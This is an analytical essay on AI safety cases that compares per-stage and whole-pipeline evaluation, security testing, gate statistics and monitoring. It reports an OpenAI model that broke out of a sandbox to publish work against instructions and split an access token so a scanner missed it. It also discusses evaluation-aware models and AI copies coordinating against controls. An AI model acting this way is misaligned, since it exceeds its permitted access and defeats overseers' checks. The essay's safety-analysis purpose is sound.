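The most obvious evidence comes from earlier models. Anthropic has tested them, watched employees and customers use them, and learned where its methods failed. This record suggests that a similar model, trained in a similar way, would have similar faults. It is weaker evidence about a model that differs more, and a new frontier run is meant to produce a more capable model. Anthropic's August report lists as one limitation that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

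Smaller runs provide more direct evidence about a planned change. The developer can train one small model on the old data and another on the new data, give both the same post-training, and compare them. If the new data make the small model more honest, that is a reason to use them in the large run, but a much weaker reason to expect any particular level of honesty from the large model. A problem can also fail to appear in small models at all, as may have happened with emergent misalignment.

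Small runs can also help to forecast capabilities. A model's average error in predicting text tends to fall smoothly as developers use more computing power, so they can use several small runs to estimate the error of a large one. But a smooth improvement in prediction can produce a sudden improvement at a task. Suppose a break-in takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time, independently of the others, will succeed in about 3% of attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed in about 35% of attempts, and at 97% it will succeed in about 74%. A small error in forecasting how reliably a model performs each step can therefore cause a large error in forecasting how often the break-in succeeds.

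Forecasts based on past progress are also limited because the pace is changing. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. A forecast fitted to the earlier pace would allow for only about half of the current year's progress. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic warned investors that this help from AI could take AI progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". A careful safety case would give a range of forecasts and plan for the fastest progress in it.

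Once the run begins, checkpoints replace part of the forecast with measurements. The developer can decide in advance to test the model after, for example, each tenth of the run, and to stop if it exceeds a stated level of dangerous capability. This is probably the best way to deal with an uncertain forecast, because the case written before the run then has to justify only the first tenth. However, a pretraining checkpoint only continues text, so testers have to fine-tune it before they can see much of what it can do, and later post-training may bring out capabilities they missed. Stopping also gets harder for the company as it spends more on the run.

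Security, by contrast, can be tested before training starts, because the computers that will hold the weights already exist. Anthropic can hire people to attack them and then fix the weaknesses they find. Amodei proposes that outside auditors run simulated attacks at every frontier company. If skilled attackers repeatedly fail, that is good evidence that thieves of similar skill would fail too, but weaker evidence about the most capable states, which Greenblatt doubted any company could soon keep out. The tests also go out of date, and the weights will need protection for as long as they are dangerous.

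### What better security leaves open

Security evidence bears on the claim about the run, that nobody will steal the weights. Theft is the main risk such a claim has to cover, because the model is only predicting text during pretraining. But even perfect security would not show that the base model lacks knowledge of biological weapons or a tendency to deceive its testers. If the model had either, Anthropic would have protected a dangerous model from theft and would then give it tools and put it to work.

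The security required does depend on the forecast of the model's capabilities, though, because a thief will spend more to steal a more capable model and can do more damage with it. If Anthropic protected the weights well enough for the model it expected and got a much more capable one, the security tests would still be accurate but the protection could be inadequate. The security team would need to state the level of capability it had planned for, and somebody would have to compare each checkpoint with that level.

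A realistic safety case for starting a pretraining run might claim only that the data had passed certain checks, that small models trained on them had behaved acceptably, and that the developer would stop the run if a checkpoint passed a stated limit. A later gate would address whether the finished model is safe to use. Anthropic plans to experiment with a delay that could serve as this gate. It will wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it for research that makes future models more capable, though alignment and security research are exempt. Two weeks is a short time to look for deception, but testers would have the actual model to examine.

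Amodei's proposed law goes further by letting governments block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. For pretraining, officials would have to act on a forecast, because nobody can know whether a model has reached a threshold until at least part of the run is over. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports giving governments this power but expects contested judgement calls given the state of risk assessment. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development. Regulators could enforce a cap without predicting a model's capabilities, but doing so would not show whether the weights are secure.

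### What the delay costs

Anthropic has not said how much the delay cost. It warned in the prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. If Anthropic had a three-month lead over its closest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of it.

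Lifland's group used a different measure and reached a much smaller figure. Using a model of AI progress, it estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic is delaying only one run while its research continues. By the same model, keeping to the 14-day wait as AI takes over more of the research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

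Both figures could be roughly right. A company can lose much of its lead in one generation of models while the field as a whole barely slows down. The small effect on the field also doesn't count against the delay as a security measure. If Anthropic needs six weeks to move its weights to safer computers, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents a theft, regardless of how it affects when some future capability arrives.

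Outsiders cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave anything up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because an index provider was adding the stock that same day, which forced some funds to buy it.

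The evaluators working inside Anthropic could settle much of this by using the old schedule to find out which security work was unfinished in November, then checking whether it is finished when the run begins. Their view would matter most if the work were late. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. A company that believes this will find a second delay harder to accept than the first, and Anthropic alone currently decides whether to keep the January date. OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model, which may ease the pressure a little.

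## Evaluating the whole pipeline, and how separate cases can weaken it

Stronger security and better data may make Anthropic's next pretraining run safer, but its customers will use a product that combines the resulting model with further training, monitoring software, tools and human reviewers. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed what they call a holistic safety case for such combinations. The developer divides the system into parts, assesses each one, and then assesses what the parts could do together.

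### Taking the system apart and putting it back together

Clymer and colleagues call everything a developer wants to deploy the macrosystem. It includes every running copy of the models, the software around them, and the people who review flagged output. Their method has six steps:

1. Describe the macrosystem and the decision, such as giving 1,000 test users access through a chat window.
2. Replace "no catastrophe" with specific unacceptable outcomes, for example that a model's weights leave the company's servers.
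3. Justify any assumptions that do not depend on how the AI behaves, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights without its help.
4. Divide the macrosystem into subsystems. One might be an AI agent together with the classifier that monitors it.
5. Assess the chance that any subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess the chance that several subsystems cause one together.

For the fifth step, a naive calculation gives each of n subsystems the same independent chance p of causing a disaster, so that the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 subsystems and a chance of one in 100,000 each, the total is about 1%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers react to failed attempts. Suppose a company withdraws all its models as soon as it catches one competently attempting a catastrophe. A disaster then requires that an attempt occurs and that one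 succeeds before the company catches any. If attempts are independent, the chance that a success comes first is

P(success) / [P(success) + P(caught)]

For example, suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the company catches 90%, and the rest fail unnoticed. The chance that an attempt succeeds before the company catches one is 1/91, or about 1.1%. If there is a 5% chance that any model makes a competent attempt in the period, the total risk is about 0.055%. This is below the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example of an acceptable level.

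Attempts may not be independent, because an AI system can learn from failures that nobody noticed. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest letting the system practise before measuring its success rate. If practice raised the success rate to 5% and cut the catch rate to 80%, the total risk would be about 0.29%, nearly three times the acceptable level.

The calculation also assumes that an alarm in one subsystem leads to action in all the others. A company with separate safety cases for training and deployment would need a rule to reopen the deployment case if it catches an attempt during training.

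In the sixth step, the developer looks for strategies that work better for many AI systems than for one. Many copies could attack at the same moment, before the developer can tighten its controls. Systems that run hospitals or power grids could threaten to stop working. Copies that cannot design a biological weapon alone might manage it by pooling what they know. The developer then estimates whether the systems could carry out such a strategy, perhaps by monitoring how much they can secretly communicate, or by measuring how much better research gets with 10, 100 and 1,000 copies. Finally, it asks whether they would try. They might, for example, if a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's safety training) spread from one copy to the next.

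Clymer and colleagues concede that this step is much harder than assessing individual subsystems. For instance, it would be difficult to test whether 1,000 models could coordinate to take over a mock company. Such scenarios were speculative in 2024, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 acted as a group.

The method covers interactions between parts that run at the same time, but training stages run one after another. Because the stages change the same weights, they can interact without any AI system communicating or intending anything. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, for example, reasoning training undid earlier safety training. Clymer and colleagues write that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training, but do not work out how. In an adapted sixth step, developers would have to assess how each stage changes the effects of the others, as well as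 what the finished systems could do together.

### Effects that build up after training

After one company trains and releases a model, another may host it, and a third may add instructions, filters and a database before users add their own preferences. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) proposes that auditors study the "cascade", meaning how these components change each other's effects.

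Their example is a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a classifier bought from another supplier labels the case a crisis. The chatbot's language model writes a therapeutic reply, and the system files a formal report with the company. Each component may have done what its maker intended, but together they turned a passing complaint into a workplace health case.

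An audit of the classifier alone would miss this, because the result also depends on the messages the database supplied. An audit of the whole chatbot might show that it files too many reports, but not why. Usually, no company in the chain can see or control all the components. AI agents make the problem harder because they may choose their tools during a task, so the chain can differ from one run to the next. Neumann and Singh want auditors to trace how information changes as it passes between components, and to repeat tests under different configurations, in addition to testing individual models.

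The chatbot is an illustration, and Neumann and Singh did not try their method on a real system. Their argument is strongest for products that several companies build together. A developer that trains, tests and deploys its own model can see every component if it chooses to, although its teams may know little about each other's work. Openness also carries a risk, since publishing a product's safety instructions can help attackers get round them.

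Engineers at York had described a similar gap between model developers and the people who use their models in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025). They call work on a model's general capabilities "upstream" and traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it, "downstream". The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and in a factory, where the main danger is to maintenance staff. Whether a jailbreak that succeeds in tens of percent of attempts is acceptable also depends on what the model can do and who is exposed to it, though that rate looks terrible beside traditional targets of about one unsafe failure in a million hours.

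Some engineering standards let a manufacturer analyse a component before anyone knows where it will go. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult even for an electric car motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle plus one per front wheel, or motors only at the rear. Analysing every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing an actual car. A base model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a pretraining team would find it even harder to cover them all.

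McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream teams could instead tell downstream teams about general ways a model goes wrong. For example, a model often performs worse on data unlike its training data. A downstream team building a self-driving car could turn this into a specific question, such as whether a model trained on French roads will misread German signs. This division of labour is sensible, but they present the details as a research problem.

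*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument as a whole-system approach, but the argument also contains modules. A diagram in McDermid and colleagues' paper shows four: the ethics of using the AI at all, the safety of the system around the model, the safety of a model built for one purpose, and the safety of a general-purpose model. A reviewer starts with the use and works down to the model, whereas a case for pretraining starts with the model, before anyone has settled the use. Supporters of whole-system arguments can therefore accept modules and still object to arguing about pretraining by itself.

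### The objection to a pretraining safety case

*Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) mentions a "pretraining safety case" as one possible component. Feakins and colleagues object that separate components would "necessarily split the holistic pipeline of safety evaluation", even though the steps of developing a model are interrelated.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise AI researchers for the opposite habit of concentrating on deployment. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and test flights confirm only part of its safety. A developer that tests a finished model and finds no dangerous behaviour has therefore left out most of the safety argument. They want evidence from every stage, combined in a single safety case.

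Their own example starts with the goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. They divide this goal by hazard, covering deceptive alignment and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they look for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. A separate argument deals with weapons knowledge that the model acquires in pretraining. The developer first uses RLHF to try to reduce how much of this knowledge the model reveals, then adds another kind of safety training. Finally, a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

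Gaps between stages are easier to notice if a developer divides the safety case by hazard first, because one branch then covers a subject such as weapons knowledge from the pretraining data to the released product. Dividing the case by stage first spreads that subject across several documents, which somebody then has to connect. Even when the case is divided by hazard first, an author can still leave out a hazard altogether.

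"Necessarily" is too strong, because a developer could keep separate stage cases as modules of a larger one. Feakins and colleagues themselves write that safety cases can include both system-level and component-level analysis. UK AISI also defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment context, which allows a case about one run. The objection is much stronger against a pretraining case that a company approves in isolation and then files away.

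None of these York papers includes an experiment comparing one safety case with several. Ibrahim Habli co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### A model that would not stop

OpenAI encountered a failure between stages with the long-running model that had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and had to pause its internal use. When a sandbox blocked earlier models, they usually gave up and returned to the user, but this one often kept trying.

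In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model, and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The benchmark's own instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then posting its work publicly.

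In another task, the model found that other systems had successful but private solutions, and tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It openly described what it was doing to the user and in its reasoning.

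Suppose OpenAI had written a separate safety case for each stage. It could have correctly reported in the training case that the model was good at long tasks, and in the internal deployment case that the scanner recognised tokens and that other controls blocked forbidden actions. But the deployment case would also have contained the interface assumption that a model stops when a control blocks it, which nobody had needed to write down before.

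The repair also involved more than one stage of the pipeline. OpenAI built new evaluations from the observed failures and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in use. It found that its models forgot instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing. No serious circumvention had occurred in the several weeks after access was restored, though this is a short record of limited use.

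This episode supports evaluating the complete system, because the danger came from combining a persistent model with controls that examined one action at a time. But testing the complete system for ten minutes per task would probably have missed the danger too, because the tests also needed to run about as long as real use. OpenAI found the problems by giving a few employees access and watching closely, which is also a way of dividing the process into stages. The episode is therefore a much stronger argument for following a stage's tests with later checks than for abandoning stages.

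### Why several approvals can be weaker than one

The most direct worry is that nobody is responsible for the hazards between stages. Neumann and Singh make this point about supply chains, where each company controls only its own part. Applying it to teams within one company is an inference, but the Hugging Face incident is some evidence for it, because the attack came from an evaluation, outside the stages that OpenAI monitored most closely.

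Approval can also make later reviewers less careful. McDermid and colleagues observe that traditional safety engineering treats deployment as the critical decision and gives later updates less scrutiny. A pipeline with a gate after each stage creates several such decisions. If the pretraining team has passed its gate, the reinforcement-learning team may assume the base model needs no further review, even if the approval covered only a few of its properties. Feakins and colleagues criticise other researchers for misreading British military standards to mean that "testing can stop" once a developer has one convincing case. This misreading suggests that people can easily treat an approval as the end of testing. Nobody appears to have measured whether gates in AI companies make later reviewers less careful.

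Another problem is that the people who write a case usually want it to pass. Greenblatt has argued that writing safety cases could harm researchers' judgement, and Feakins and colleagues connect his concern with "paper safety", their term for cases that rubber-stamp a decision. Dividing the case may make this worse, because an author who cannot settle a doubt can turn it into an assumption about another stage. The document then looks stronger, although nobody has learned anything. Anthropic stated openly that its sketch assumed a non-deceptive base model, but a team under pressure might state such an assumption less prominently, or not at all.

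Changes create more work than splitting the case is supposed to save. New pretraining data, like the new memory system in Kelly's example, could require re-examining the case for every later stage. A single case would need most of the same re-examination, but splitting spreads it across teams with different deadlines, and one of them may keep using an outdated argument.

Finally, stage reviews may reduce the effort spent on the final test. This is also an inference, since companies could increase their testing budgets. But if the budget is fixed, the loss can be surprisingly large.

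### The same thousand tests, used differently

Suppose a developer runs the complete system on 1,000 independent tasks that resemble real use and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which is the 95% upper confidence bound. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.3%. A higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When a test has no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately this bound.

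Suppose that four stages must all work, and the developer divides the trials equally among them. If each stage passes 250 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.2%. If each team reports its own bound and a reviewer adds them, the total is about 4.8%, or 16 times the bound from testing the whole pipeline.

Even this is a little too favourable. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be nearly 20%. To be 95% confident in all four at once, the reviewer can require 98.75% confidence in each, which raises the bounds to about 1.7% each and about 7% in total.

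However, a reviewer who sees all the results together can set a tighter bound than the sum of the four worst cases. If all four stages were as bad as their individual bounds allow, at least one of the 1,000 trials would almost certainly have failed. If the stage failure rates added up to more than 1.2%, the chance of seeing no failures in any stage would be below 5%, so 1.2% is a valid bound on the total. Much of the loss comes from reviewing the results separately and can be recovered by pooling them, without any new tests.

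| What the developer does with 1,000 failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tests the complete system every time | 0.3% |
| Tests four stages 250 times each and pools the results | 1.2%, plus interactions |
| Tests four stages 250 times each and adds the separate bounds | 4.8%, plus interactions |
| Adds the separate bounds after correcting for having four | 7%, plus interactions |

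"Plus interactions" may be the largest entry in the table. The stage tests give no upper bound on failures that appear only when the stages are combined, while tests of the complete system include any such failures that occur in the tested tasks. The calculation also does not address how to test a stage such as pretraining, since a multiple-choice question for a base model is not equivalent to a task for a finished agent.

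None of these bounds is close to traditional safety targets. A developer would need about three million successes in a row to show by testing alone that fewer than one task in a million fails. With either kind of testing, the developer also needs arguments for why the system should be safe.

The result reverses, and separate testing gives stronger evidence, when any one of several barriers is enough to prevent harm. Suppose a dangerous action has to get past both a sandbox and a monitor. The developer tests each barrier 500 times without a failure, which gives an upper bound of about 0.6% for each. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 0.6% × 0.6%, or about 0.0036%. Correcting for having two bounds raises this to about 0.0054%, still more than 50 times lower than the 0.3% bound from testing the complete system 1,000 times.

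Independence does most of the work in that calculation. Clymer and colleagues give the general rule:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

The first term is the chance that the monitor fails on an action that has already got past the sandbox. Those actions may be unusually clever or odd in form, so the monitor may miss far more of them than of ordinary ones. If it misses half, the combined bound is 50% × 0.6% = 0.3%, which is no better than the bound from testing the whole. The developer's separate tests would not reveal this, because they never ran the monitor on the actions that got past the sandbox.

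McDermid and colleagues call a shared weakness of this kind a common mode failure. They are particularly doubtful about using one AI system to show that another is safe, because models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. The same applies to two safeguards built from one base model. OpenAI relies on four layers of protection, so its reviewers would need evidence of how well each layer works when the others have failed.

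Retries also weaken a gate. Suppose a review lets a bad model through 20% of the time. If a team submits such a model five times and the results are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Several gates help if they all test for the same fault and their errors are independent. With one attempt at each of four such gates, a bad model would pass them all only 0.16% of the time. With five attempts at each, that rises to about 20%, the same as for one gate and one attempt.

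Real attempts are rarely independent. A model that failed a good test may keep failing it, which makes retries less dangerous than the calculation suggests. But a team may also learn what the reviewers check and adjust the model until it passes, without fixing the underlying fault. Teams should be free to fix a model and try again, but a reviewer needs to know how many earlier versions failed and what changed.

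### What separate tests do better

The comparison above assumed that every trial takes the same resources. Clymer and colleagues find individual subsystems much easier to assess, and testing one component can take far fewer resources. An agent might need many hours to complete a realistic task, while a classifier can label thousands of recorded actions in minutes. With four stages and pooled results, separate tests match the 0.3% bound if each takes a quarter of the resources of a whole-pipeline trial, because the developer can then run 4,000 of them. If reviewers add the separate bounds without pooling, each test must take one-sixteenth of the resources. Running more tests can therefore make up for the lost precision, but it cannot reveal an interaction that the tests leave out.

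Separate tests also help to find the cause of a failure. If a complete system leaks a password, the fault could lie in the training data, the reward, the sandbox or the monitor, and a developer that knows only the overall failure rate may repair the wrong part. Neumann and Singh similarly point out that an audit of a whole application can show that something went wrong without showing which component was responsible.

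Early tests can save a great deal of money and reduce exposure to danger. A base model with an unacceptable level of weapons knowledge is cheaper to reject before reinforcement learning than after it. A test of only the complete pipeline also comes too late to inform some decisions, such as whether to begin training and create weights that somebody could steal.

The final test is weakest when the model can recognise it. Suppose a model recognises 950 of 1,000 test tasks and behaves well on them because it knows they are tests. Only the other 50 provide evidence about its behaviour in real use. If the model passes all 50, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%, not the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 tasks. The developer may not know which tasks the model failed to recognise, or whether there were any.

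Evidence from earlier stages can help here. A weaker checkpoint may be less able to recognise a test, and reviewers can inspect the tasks and graders to see whether training rewarded deception. This inspection does not depend on how the model behaves when tested. It cannot establish how the final model will behave, as the experiments on subliminal learning and emergent misalignment show, but it can give reviewers a reason to distrust a final evaluation that finds no problems.

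These replies justify separate tests more clearly than separate safety cases. A developer could run all of these tests and put the results in a single argument. A separate safety case is most justified when someone has to make a separate decision, such as whether to start a costly run, and needs the argument by then.

### What a combined approach would need

A combined approach would keep the stage tests and gates but make one person responsible for the total risk. Feakins and colleagues' risk owner could fill this role, with authority over every stage and a limit on the sum of the risks that the stages accept. They also recommend a hazard log, which safety engineers use to track each hazard and the work still to do on it. For AI training, each entry would need to follow a hazard across stages. An entry based on OpenAI's long-horizon model might look like this:

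| Where the developer looks | What it needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | How often does the model keep trying after a control blocks it? |
| Sandbox tests | Does the sandbox hold for as long as the longest permitted task? |
| Monitor tests | How many of the actions that get past the sandbox does the monitor catch? |
| Tests of the complete system | How often does the model get round a block in realistic tasks with every safeguard on? |
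| Limited internal use | What has the model done that none of the tests covered? |

The third question is about the conditional probability in Clymer and colleagues' rule. To answer it, the developer has to collect actions that get past the sandbox and test the monitor on them. Answering the fourth question requires a budget that stage teams cannot use up beforehand. The right size depends on how much cheaper the stage tests are and how likely interactions seem, so there is no general formula.

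Each approval would also need conditions for reopening it. For example, the case for internal deployment might lapse if the next model works much longer without help than the one the developer tested. Reviewers at a gate should see every failed submission and use some fresh tests each time. If a company wants to keep the chance of passing a bad model to 20% over five independent attempts, the chance of passing it on each attempt can be only about 4.4%.

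Somebody also has to argue that the system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read such an argument, called a "risk case", alongside the safety case. McDermid and colleagues think this could be valuable for advanced AI because so much about it is uncertain. Feakins and colleagues object that British military authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that engineers originally meant them to replace safety cases. These objections are a reason to use the term carefully, but a weaker reason to reject an opposing argument that is read alongside the safety case. OpenAI's written dissent already serves part of this purpose for single training runs. For a whole pipeline, the dissenter would need access to every stage's evidence and enough time to look for dangers that arise from combining the stages.

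After the tests, the developer would allow limited use, with close monitoring and a working way to withdraw access. OpenAI's experience suggests that this finds problems that tests miss, but it only suits hazards that people can tolerate happening once. OpenAI quickly withdrew the work its model had posted on GitHub, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries. That did little harm, but if the same persistence had led a model to publish weapon-making instructions, withdrawing them would have come too late. For hazards like that, the developer has to rely on evidence it can gather before anyone uses the system.
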